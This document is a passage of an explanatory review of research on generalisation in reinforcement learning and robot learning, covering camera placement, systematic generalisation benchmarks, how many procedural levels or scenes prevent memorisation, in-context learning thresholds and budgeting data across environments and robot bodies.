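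A hand camera can also miss what the robot needs to see. In two of six further simulated tasks, the target started outside the hand camera's view, and using that camera alone worked worse than using the fixed one in both training and testing. Across all six tasks, with objects in new starting positions, the success rate averaged 69.6% with the hand camera, 55.6% with the fixed camera and 67.4% with both.

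Hsu and colleagues got 84.4% by using both cameras and penalising the network for taking more information than it needed from the fixed camera. But they used a sample from the test distribution to choose the strength of the penalty, which gives their score an advantage over the other three. For the cup robot, the practical lesson is to put one camera on the gripper and keep another that can find the cup across the kitchen, while limiting how much the policy relies on the second camera.

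### Movement and language

An agent that moves sees each object from many distances and angles. To measure how much this helps, Hill and colleagues returned to colours and shapes in 3D and compared the agent with a classifier that had the same network apart from its last layer. The classifier received only the first image of an episode, which showed two objects, and had to predict whether the object named in the instruction was on the left or the right. The agent started from the same image but could walk to the object. On new combinations, the classifier scored 0.80 and the agent scored 1.00 in all five runs.

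This is the clearest difference in the study, but it has several possible causes. Hill and colleagues credit the variety of views in training, which works like adding altered copies of each picture to a dataset. But the agent could also walk closer during the test, when a distant hat might be hard to recognise. The classifier's training accuracy was only 0.95, so it had some trouble even with familiar combinations. The agent also learned from rewards, while the classifier was given the correct answers. Training the classifier on many views of each pair and testing it on a single image would help separate these causes.

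All these tasks came with very regular instructions, which might themselves have taught the agent to treat colour and shape as separate. Hill and colleagues therefore built a grid task that an agent could do with or without language. Each room contained four objects of one kind and four of another, such as red squares and red circles. Each object of the correct kind earned a reward of 1, and touching one of the other kind ended the episode. An agent told the name of the correct kind could earn 4 every time. An agent that wasn't told could at best guess, then collect the other three if the guess was right, for an average of 2.

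To compare the two fairly, Hill and colleagues counted only episodes in which the first object was correct. The agents trained on half of the colour-shape combinations and were tested on the other half. The agent without language did somewhat worse on both halves, by similar amounts, and the difference almost disappeared with more training. Language was therefore not necessary for generalisation in this task. That may not apply to lifting and putting, which require the agent to combine a known verb with a known noun. In this task, after a lucky first guess, the agent only has to look for more objects like the one it has just collected.

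### Harder combinations

Hill and colleagues did not claim that their agent was fully systematic, and later tests used harder combinations. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, introduced gSCAN, which extends Lake and Baroni's commands to a grid with coloured shapes. A typical command is to walk to the small red circle cautiously, which means looking both ways before each step. From more than 300,000 demonstrations, a standard network learned to carry out 97.7% of ordinary new commands exactly. It then scored:

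- 55% when the command named a yellow square by both colour and shape, with very large differences between training runs;
- 35% when it had to call a circle "small" that had been "large" or simply "the circle" in training;
- 23% when it had to pull something "while spinning", after learning the two separately;
- 5% on "cautiously" after 50 examples of the word, and 0% after one;
- 0% when the target was to the south-west, a direction missing from training.

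These failures don't contradict the simulated-room results. The gSCAN network receives a symbolic description of the whole grid and produces its full list of actions without receiving new observations. It therefore lacks both the agent-centred view and the stream of new images that helped Hill and colleagues' agent.

A better network solved much of gSCAN without any change to the world. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, used a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and let information flow in both directions between the words and the grid. It scored at least 99% on five of the eight tests, including yellow squares and "small" circles, but 0% on south-west targets and on "cautiously" after one example, and 22% on pulling while spinning. In the last case it ended in the right square 88% of the time, so most of its failures came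 from combining the two ways of moving. It also needed a lot of data for such a small language, as performance on most tests fell sharply with less than about 40% of the 360,000 training examples.

When the target was to the south-west, the network often reached the correct row or the correct column, but never both. A view that rotated with the agent might prevent this failure. An agent that turned south would then see the target ahead and to its right, just as it sees a south-east target when facing east, so the missing direction would look like a familiar one.

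In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on a constantly changing stream of tasks that each required combining known parts. They reported that it became as systematic as people, and they considered this an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Like Hill and colleagues, they improved generalisation by changing the training experience.

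Two later papers dispute how far that success extends. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of the training setup. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested Lake and Baroni's model and found that it struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training data. If they are right, practice at combining parts teaches a network to handle new combinations only under the kinds of rule it has practised, so designers have to include in training any other kinds they expect it to need.

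## How many levels prevent memorisation

Hill and colleagues' agent understood "not" better after practising it with more words, and agents also do better in new levels after training in more levels. An agent trained in only a few levels can earn full reward without learning anything it could use elsewhere. Suppose the cup robot trains in five simulated kitchens, each with different tiles. Its network can learn that blue tiles mean "two metres forward, then left" and white tiles mean "straight on". This earns as much reward as looking for the cup would. In 10,000 kitchens, the robot would have to memorise 10,000 routes, and learning to look for the cup is probably easier.

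To detect memorisation, researchers train separate agents on different numbers of levels, then compare each agent's score on its training levels with its score on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on few levels score near the maximum on those levels and far lower on new ones. As the number of training levels grows, the score on new levels rises until the two scores match.

### CoinRun and Procgen

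*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) measured both curves in CoinRun, a video game built for the purpose. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin without hitting an obstacle. The coin is always at the far right, so the test can't distinguish seeking the coin from running right. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, either on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five training runs.

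| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues report that the small network overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. With 4,000 levels, the larger network did almost as well on new levels as on those it had trained on. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the network, and it also varies between games. In randomly generated mazes, the larger network, with a memory added, solved 99.2% of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87.5% of new ones. It needed about 64,000 training mazes to bring the two scores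 within a percentage point of each other.

The following year, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the measurement in the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game and needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The 200 or 500 levels commonly used with Procgen are therefore too few to prevent memorisation in most of the games. Sets of that size are suitable for comparing algorithms, but they are a poor guide to how many levels a training world needs.

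In many of the games, the score on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough. The earlier study found the same in a harder version of CoinRun with many coins per level, where the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually makes the training score worse. Both studies suggest that a large set of levels acts as an accidental curriculum, in which skills from some levels help with others, but neither tested this explanation directly.

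The Procgen study also tested what agents learn from levels in a fixed order, roughly as in the Atari games long used as a benchmark. Every episode began at the same level. An agent that finished a level moved on to the next, and one that failed started again from the first. Agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when Cobbe and colleagues presented levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

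### What newer work has changed

Levels are now very easy to produce in simple worlds. *XLand-100B* (2024) describes XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world that runs at millions of steps per second on a graphics processor and comes with four ready-made collections of a million tasks each. Designers have little reason to train on only a few hundred levels in such a world.

The required number of levels also varies between environments. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found that about 1,000 levels closed the gap in four grid-world tasks, compared with more than 10,000 in two Procgen games. They attribute the difference to the greater variability of Procgen levels, although the grid-world agents also used a different learning method.

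Agents can memorise from demonstrations too. Andres and colleagues trained grid-world agents to imitate recordings of between 68 and 296 levels. Without further reinforcement learning, these agents did poorly across the full range of levels. In the two Procgen games, recordings from more varied levels helped more than recordings of better play.

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared agents' scores with random play on the same levels. In Heist, where the player must get past locks to reach a gem, agents trained for 25 million steps on 200 levels averaged 6.94 on those levels, against 3.54 for random play. On new levels they averaged 3.00, against 3.15 for random play. The agents had learned a good deal about their 200 levels but nothing detectable about Heist in general. Without the random-play score, a reader might mistake the 3.00 for partial transfer.

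These studies all test agents that have stopped learning. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that keep learning. Its experiments use a grid world called Banyan, in which the agent makes a goal object by combining and transforming other objects in the right order. The agent trained on ten collections of tasks in succession, and the researchers varied how many layouts and recipe structures each collection contained. With more of both, the agent's success fell less when it moved to a new collection.

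But too much variety slowed later learning. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures per collection, success at the end of each stage rose from 69% in the first to 94% in the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from 79% in the third stage to 81% in the tenth. Meanwhile, the agent's success on the first collection improved from 77% to 93% without further practice on it. Seth and colleagues infer that the agent was still learning what all the tasks had in common but had stopped adapting to each new collection. Larger networks and three methods designed for continual learning did not restore the improvement, and the same pattern appeared in a world with simulated physics. A robot that will keep learning in its owner's kitchen may therefore need less varied training than one whose network stays fixed, though the right amount can't be determined from experiments in grid worlds.

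### Uncertainty about the level

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain why perfect play in the training levels can be poor preparation even for new levels from the same generator. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a map at the entrance or peek through the windows of the enclosures, and peeking works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so peeking only lowers its reward. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5% of them, it would do better to peek, but training gives it no reward for learning that.

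The map contains all the information the robot needs, so in the ordinary sense the task is fully observable. What is missing is knowledge of how to interpret new maps. Let D be the agent's experience in its training levels, and let M be one possible account of how all levels work, including the new ones. Many different M fit D equally well. If the agent starts from reasonable prior beliefs, its expected return on new levels is

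J(π) = average of J_M(π) over M drawn from P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is the return of policy π if M is true. This is the same as the return in a game that secretly draws one M at the start of each episode and never reveals which. Ghosh and colleagues call this game an epistemic POMDP, meaning a partially observable decision process in which the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know rather than something it can't see.

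For example, an agent might enter a room with two doors, where a sign shows which one is the exit. The agent has memorised the signs in its training levels, so it can't interpret a new one. It has learned only that the exit is on the left with probability 0.6. If it picks the wrong door, it returns to the start and may try again.

A policy without memory that always goes left gets out at once in 60% of new levels and never gets out of the other 40%. Suppose instead that the agent goes left with probability q on every attempt. It now gets out of every level eventually, and the average number of attempts is

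0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q)

The average number of attempts is smallest, at 1.98, when q and 1 − q are in the ratio √0.6 to √0.4, which gives q ≈ 0.55. An agent with memory can do better by going left first and then right if that fails, which takes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 attempts on average.

If the agent had only one attempt, always going left would be best, because it succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 51% for the mixed policy. An ordinary image classifier also gets only one attempt per picture. Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a game in which the agent keeps guessing what a picture shows until it gets the answer right. A standard algorithm produced an agent that repeated its first wrong guess indefinitely. Agents that guessed at random after a mistake, or worked through the remaining options in order, did just as well on the training pictures and better on new ones.

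Training on more levels reduces the agent's uncertainty about which door is correct. An agent that has seen thousands of signs can learn to read them, so its confidence in the correct door approaches 1 and it rarely needs a second attempt.

Keshari's experiments show how much randomness in choosing actions can affect test scores. A trained network assigns a probability to each action, and a researcher can test it either by sampling actions from those probabilities or by always taking the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, the same networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that agents without sampling may repeat a failing action forever, as in the two-door room, but did not isolate the cause. In another game, FruitBot, sampling did worse in all six training runs.

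Making an agent act more randomly is therefore not a reliable remedy. Cobbe and colleagues found that extra randomness in training helped in CoinRun, but Ghosh and colleagues prove that it can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each level. Their method trains four policies on different, overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. The final agent can take any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability, so its behaviour varies most where they disagree. With 200 training levels, it beat a standard algorithm on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard agent's score on new levels fell during training to below the untrained network's score, but the new method avoided this decline.

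### Thresholds in models that learn from context

The agent with memory in the two-door room learns something about the level during the episode. Large language models do this on a larger scale when they are given a few examples of a new task in their input and, as often happens, continue correctly without any change to the network. Researchers can generate thousands of artificial tasks of this kind, which makes it easier to find the point at which models stop memorising and start using a general method.

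Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made tasks from a standard set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. The network saw a series of labelled images and had to label the next one. With few training tasks, it memorised them all and gained nothing from the examples. With more, it used the examples to recognise which training task it had been given. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned new tasks from the examples alone. It even learned to classify pictures of clothing, with 62% accuracy after 99 examples.

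Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used a simpler problem for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees up to 16 examples of an input x and an output y = w·x + noise, and predicts y for the next x. There are two ideal ways to estimate w:

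- Memorising: average the w of all training tasks, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is its total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise.
- General: use ridge regression, w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y collect the examples. This needs no list of earlier tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising method, which training should favour because it always gives the lowest error on those tasks. As the number of tasks grew, the network moved gradually towards the general method. Raventós and colleagues also varied the number of examples per task and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more examples of the same tasks pushed the network towards memorising, while above it they brought the network closer to the general method, even though memorising would have given lower error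 on the training tasks.

The threshold only roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32 numbers. This is encouraging for worlds with many varying factors, because the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length. A smaller network had a lower threshold, of 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorise. In CoinRun, the larger network needed fewer levels, which seems to conflict with this result. But the small network there solved only about 90% of levels even with an unlimited supply, so it had trouble with the game itself as well as with generalising.

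*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds the same shift from memorising to generalising in several other artificial settings, and *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces it in a mathematical model. When that model trains on few tasks, its training error falls almost to zero while its error on new tasks grows. According to *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), the performance gap between old and new tasks can shrink partly because the learner gets worse at the old ones.

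The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) treats each task as a direction in space and trains networks only on directions within a certain angle of a central one. The networks could handle tasks in nearly the opposite direction only when the training angle reached about 120 degrees. By analogy, training a robot in a million kitchens of one style may not prepare it for kitchens of another style.

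It is uncertain how much of this applies to embodied agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, extend the theory to networks that predict what an agent will see next, which they train on simulated mazes and on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Such a network can recognise a familiar world or learn an unfamiliar one from recent experience. Recognition leaves an error that more experience can't remove, because the new world may match none of the old ones. The upper bound on the error of learning shrinks roughly as

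√(|O||S||A| / T)

where O, S and A are the sets of possible observations, states and actions, and T is the amount of recent experience. A complicated world therefore requires a long memory as well as many training worlds. Wang and colleagues report that their experiments agree with the theory. The proof assumes, however, that the recent experience covers all states and actions evenly, while a robot that chooses its own route may never open half of the cupboards.

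Results with agents that act are less encouraging. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) trained several methods on recordings from 12 Procgen games and tested them on the other four, and none of the methods improved with experience in the new games. Twelve games are far fewer than the thousands of tasks in the regression experiments, so this failure doesn't rule out a threshold. Two results described above resemble what happens below a threshold. More practice on 50 mazes made the standard agent worse in new mazes, and the Heist agents improved on their 200 levels without improving elsewhere.

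### Estimating the number for a new world

Since the required number depends on the world, the network and the training, a designer has to measure it:

1. Generate a long list of levels in random order and set some aside for testing. Use the first 100 of the rest as the smallest training set, the first 400 as the next, then 1,600, 6,400 and so on. Because each set contains all the smaller ones, any change in the scores comes from adding levels rather than replacing them.
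2. Train the same network for the same number of steps on each set, with at least three runs per set. If possible, repeat everything with a second list, since a set of 100 levels may be unusually easy or hard.
3. Score the final networks on their training levels and on the test levels. Keshari recommends using the same rule for choosing actions on both, fixing all random seeds, and measuring random play on both sets of levels.
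4. Plot both curves and stop where the difference falls below a tolerance chosen in advance, provided the test score is well above random play and has stopped rising.

The last condition matters because scores on training levels and new levels can converge while more levels would still improve performance. In the many-coin version of CoinRun, agents trained on 6,400 levels almost closed the gap, scoring 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored 15.9 on new ones.

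Estimating the number of levels needed from small training sets is risky. In Cobbe and colleagues' mazes, the gap between training and test scores was 15 points with both 4,000 and 8,000 training mazes, because both scores rose equally, but it fell to about one point with 64,000. A designer who stopped at 8,000 might have wrongly concluded that more mazes would not help.

The designer should also repeat the measurement at the chosen size with as much training as the final agent will get. In Keshari's StarPilot runs on 200 levels, the gap was indistinguishable from zero after 8 million steps and 2.1 points after 25 million. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so the extra training may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

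## Dividing a budget between more worlds and more practice in each

A designer who knows how many levels an agent needs may still be unable to afford them. A real kitchen takes time to reach and set up, a simulated one takes computing time, and money spent on a new kitchen can't also pay for practice in the old ones. When people teach a robot by demonstration, the data costs roughly

cost = M × (a + K × b)

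where M is the number of places, a is the cost of setting up in each one, K is the number of demonstrations per place, and b is the cost of one demonstration. With a fixed budget, a higher K means a lower M.

### Places, objects and repetitions

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured the effects of adding more training environments and of adding more demonstrations in each. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In one of their two main tasks, the robot tilts a bottle over a mug and then sets the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, so they could work in many ordinary places without moving a robot.

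Each policy learned one task by imitation, and the researchers tested it only on objects or in places new to it. Testers awarded up to 3 points for each step of the task, and a policy's score is the share of possible points it earned. To separate the effects of variety and repetition, the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one place. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects, using from a small fraction to all of the demonstrations. They did the same with one object in 32 places, and with 32 places that each had a different object.

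Handling new objects required less variety in training than handling new places. With 8 training objects, the score on unfamiliar ones was above 0.8, and with 32 it passed 0.9. Extra demonstrations helped only up to about 50 per pair of place and object. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores levelled off after about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations in total. Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16.

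Lin and colleagues therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. They tested this approach on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, and four people collected the data for both in an afternoon. After training on 32 place-object pairs, the robot succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90.0% with chargers in eight new places, with two new objects in each. The original tasks had similar success rates, 85.0% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse. Success varied between places, with standard deviations of 10 to 19 points, so a robot that averages 90% may do much worse in a particular home.

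The remaining error, E = 1 − score, fell roughly as a power law in the number of pairs, N:

E = βN^(−α)

Two published figures for the mouse task give an idea of the exponent. The policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, and the researchers' fitted line predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. If both points lie on the line, then

α ≈ ln(0.067/0.010) / ln(1,191/32) ≈ 0.53, and β ≈ 0.41

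These are estimates from rounded numbers and may differ somewhat from the fitted values. By these estimates, four times as many pairs would roughly halve the error. With 128 pairs, E would be about 0.03 and the score about 0.97. At 50 demonstrations per pair, 1,191 pairs would need about 60,000 demonstrations, more than the whole study collected.

This line is too weak a basis for budgeting for a score of 0.99. It rests on six points, the largest at 32 pairs, and Lin and colleagues did not test the prediction. They also acknowledge that some error may remain however many places they add, but they had too few points to estimate how much. If the remaining error were 0.02, adding places could never bring the score to 0.99.

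Within the tested range, the result can help a team plan its time. Suppose setting up in a new place takes 20 minutes, each demonstration takes half a minute, and the team has 24 hours to work (invented figures). With 120 demonstrations per place, each place takes 80 minutes, so the team can cover 18 places. With 50 demonstrations, each place takes 45 minutes, so the team can cover 32, and by the estimate above the error would be about a quarter lower. If setup took a whole day, the team might manage only a few places, and it would then make sense to bring several objects to each.

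The recipe also depends on the vision network. Lin and colleagues started with a large network pretrained on many images and fine-tuned all of it. Their policy scored 0.90 on the pouring task. With the same demonstrations, the score was 0.66 with a smaller pretrained version and 0.03 when the network was trained from scratch. So 32 places were enough for a large network with extensive pretraining on images. A team with a weaker network might gain more by replacing it than by visiting more places.

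### More scenes with the same amount of computing

Lin and colleagues trained for longer when they had more data, so their comparison is about the effort of collecting demonstrations. In simulation, computing time is often the scarce resource. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues kept computing time roughly constant while they varied the number of scenes. They started with a vision-language-action model trained on recordings of real robots, then trained it further by reinforcement learning in machine-generated scenes. The robot arm had to pick up a named object and place it on another, with other objects nearby. Each added scene brought a new background and new objects but reduced the practice in every other scene.

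The table gives success rates as percentages, averaged over three training runs that used different sets of scenes.

| Training scenes | Success in training scenes | Success in 50 unseen scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 53.2 | 41.1 |
| 3 | 88.7 | 61.3 | 27.4 |
| 10 | 87.0 | 72.4 | 14.6 |
| 25 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 80.5 | 77.9 | 2.6 |

Before the reinforcement learning, the model succeeded in about 10% of attempts in these scenes. Training in one scene raised that to 53.2%, and adding 24 more scenes raised it by another 24 points. Going from 25 to 50 scenes barely raised success in unseen scenes and lowered it by about four points in the training scenes.

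Choi and colleagues also trained a policy on all 100 of their scenes and tested it on the same 100. It succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 79.2% for policies trained on only half of the scenes. Familiarity with the other half only offset the reduced practice in each scene. The researchers suspect that the plateau reflects their computing budget, and that more scenes would help again if each one received as much practice as before. They did not test this, so the plateau is useful for deciding how to spend a fixed budget but is little evidence about the value of a larger one.

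The gains carried over to scenes from other sources, though success rates were lower. With objects from a different generator, success rose from 42.7% after training in one scene to 63.3% after training in 50. With scanned household objects, success peaked after training in 25 scenes. In three tabletop scenes designed by people, it rose from 36.1% after training in one scene to 74.3% after training in 100, and was still rising at that point.

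A policy trained in those three hand-made scenes succeeded 96.7% of the time there but only 36.5% of the time in unseen generated scenes. Policies trained in three generated scenes succeeded 61.3% of the time in the same unseen scenes. Much of that 25-point advantage may arise because the same generator made the training and test scenes, which probably share styles of object and background. The advantage shrinks to about 12 points with objects from the other generator (50.0% against 38.4%) and about 14 points with the scanned objects. In the hand-made scenes, policies trained in three generated scenes reached only 47.4%.

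Generated scenes therefore keep some advantage in a fairer test, but that test used only one set of three hand-made scenes, which may be unusually alike. It doesn't show whether generated scenes are better in general. In Khanna and colleagues' comparison, virtual homes designed by people prepared agents for real homes better than generated ones did.

Choi and colleagues tested the policy trained in 100 scenes on a real arm, with ten attempts in each of 12 scenes. It succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the original model. Most of the improvement was in physical skill. Failures from poor grasps or dropped objects fell from 66.7% of attempts to 18.3%, and failures from misunderstanding the instruction fell from 18.3% to 6.7%. In one scene, the arm had to move a screwdriver, an object absent from the simulated scenes. The trained policy succeeded in five of ten attempts, while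 the original model had failed all ten. The researchers did not test the policies trained in one or ten scenes on the real arm, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the number of scenes.

### More robot bodies

A company that sells several models of robot might spend its budget on training one policy in many bodies so that it can control them all. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Bo Ai and colleagues tested how well this works for walking on flat ground. They generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The robots differed in the size of their parts, the number of knees per leg and how far their joints could move.

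The researchers trained a separate expert policy for each body by reinforcement learning, then trained one network to imitate the experts. That network receives a description of every joint, so it can control bodies with different numbers of joints. They set aside about a fifth of the bodies for testing and used between 5% and 100% of the rest for training.

Training on more bodies helped, but how long the gains continued depended on the kind of robot. For robots with four or six legs, performance on new bodies levelled off at around 100 training bodies. Humanoids, which fall over more easily, kept improving through the whole range. When the researchers trained on all kinds together, the average reward on new bodies rose from 18 with 5% of the training bodies to nearly 30 with all 817.

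To test the alternative use of the budget, Ai and colleagues kept only 5% of the bodies, about 40 robots, and recorded more of the experts' walking on each. Performance on new bodies almost reached its peak with four times the original data, and further recordings added very little. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' result for demonstrations, even though the robots, tasks and data sources were all different.

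However, each new body takes a lot of computation. Training the experts took about five days on 160 graphics processors, or roughly 19 hours on one processor per body. Beyond the first 100 bodies, most of that computation would bring little benefit for a four-legged robot, though it may still be worthwhile for humanoids. The policy trained on all 817 bodies also controlled two real robots it had never trained on. A four-legged one walked steadily on grass, gravel and cobblestones, and could still walk with a limp when the researchers restricted one of its knees. A humanoid walked in a laboratory, but less well than the four-legged robot. The training set included simulated robots with similar structures, so both real robots were new examples of familiar designs.

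### When more kinds of world make an agent worse

Lin, Choi and Ai, each working with colleagues, varied the surroundings or the agent's body but kept the task much the same. Researchers who train language-model agents often use "environment" to mean something larger, such as a whole game with its own rules, and adding environments of this kind can do harm.

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 games and puzzles that a model has to solve from images, including sudoku, Othello, counting problems on graphs, and rooms where the agent must find a key and unlock a door. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on growing sets of these games and tested it on 30 others it never trained on. Every set got the same total amount of training, and adding games sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it.

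Less practice in each game could explain such a fall, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 256 training samples for every game, letting the total grow with the number of games. Success on held-out games still peaked at 36.4% with 60 training games and fell to 23.6% with 160, while success on familiar games fell from a peak of 66.3% with 40 to 42.1% with 160. The extra games had evidently interfered with what the model learned from the others, a problem known as negative transfer.

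To test whether the rules of the games were responsible, Zhu and colleagues made two versions of each of six games, one with images and one with the same information as text. They trained a separate model on each game and one model on all six together. In the text version, average accuracy was 70.4% with separate training and 69.5% with joint training. With images, it fell from 48.4% to 43.2%, and the largest drop was in the small sudoku, from 72.9% to 59.1%. Joint training gave each game less practice in both versions, so the larger loss with images must have something to do with learning from images.

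Training on some games greatly improved accuracy on others. Training only on rotating a grid of numbers raised accuracy at reading a grid in a spiral from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly above the 43.5% reached by training on the spiral task itself. A designer therefore needs a way to find out which games to train on together.

### Choosing worlds that belong together

Zhu and colleagues look for conflict in the updates that each game makes to the network. Let gᵢ be the gradient for game i, the direction in which a small change to the network most improves performance on that game. A small step of size η in that direction changes performance on game j by approximately

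η(gᵢ · gⱼ)

Practice on one game helps the other if their two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and hurts if they point in opposite directions. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures this alignment on a scale from 1 to −1. Some pairs had strongly negative cosines in the image versions of the six games, while the cosines in the text versions were less extreme.

Their selection method combines this measure with a record of the skills each game requires. They collected 40 attempts at each game, half by the model they planned to train and half by a stronger one. A third model, GPT-5, divided the attempts into short steps, such as identifying the target's position, and merged those with the same meaning. This produced a skill profile for each game and a list of 72 core skills across all 200 games.

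The method then builds the training set one game at a time. If S is the set chosen so far, it adds the game e with the highest

gain = new skills − redundancy − conflict

New skills are those in the candidate game e that no game in the selected set S covers, with core skills counting for more. Redundancy is the similarity between the profile of e and the closest profile in S. Conflict is the size of the most negative cosine between e and any game in S, or zero if no cosine is negative. Selection stops when S covers every core skill, which took 30 games.

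The table gives results on the 30 held-out games. In "One answer" games, the model looks at an image and responds once, and the figures are percentages of correct responses. In "Many actions" games, the model makes a series of moves, and the figures are normalised returns.

| Training games | One answer | Many actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 at random | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| All 170 available | 17.6 | 8.3 |
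| All 170, with 5.7 times as much training | 20.5 | 9.8 |
| 30 selected | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 41 selected, ignoring redundancy | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| 34 selected, ignoring conflict | 18.5 | 6.8 |

The benefit is clearest in games with many actions. There, training on random games, or on games selected without considering conflict, left the model worse than it was before training. In games with one answer, the selected set did only slightly better than the full set with more training, so the method mostly saved computing time there. The same 30 games also worked better than a random 30 when the researchers trained a model from another family, without measuring skills or gradients again. This suggests that the conflicts come partly from the games and not only from one network.

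In the earlier experiment, training on 60 games not selected for compatibility produced a score of 36.4% on held-out games, which is higher than any score in the table and complicates the case for the method. The two experiments may calculate success differently. If they don't, the number of games would matter more than which games are chosen. A comparison with 60 random games under the same scoring would settle which matters more.

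### Which training world does least damage elsewhere

Some teams can afford only one or two training worlds and don't know where their agent will end up. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, asked what kind of world they should choose. They used a language model with 8 billion parameters and four worlds described entirely in text:

- WebShop, an online shop where the agent has to find a suitable product
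- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck
- ALFWorld, a house with everyday chores
- SciWorld, a laboratory with longer and more difficult procedures

They first gave the model demonstrations, because without them it almost never succeeded in SciWorld. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in one world at a time, with three runs per world, and tested it in the other three. The table gives success rates as percentages.

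| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

The first row shows the model's scores before reinforcement learning. Every other score is lower, so the agents became worse at everything they did not practise. A "robust" training world here is one that lowers these scores less. SciWorld was the most robust, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld.

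Liu and colleagues connect this order to how much the agent has to read at each step and how much planning a task requires. The two best worlds are high in both. The agent had to read an average of 1,572 characters per step in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the other worlds. The paper measures planning by the average length of an attempt, which was 33.9 steps in WebShop and between 42.0 and 44.0 in the others.

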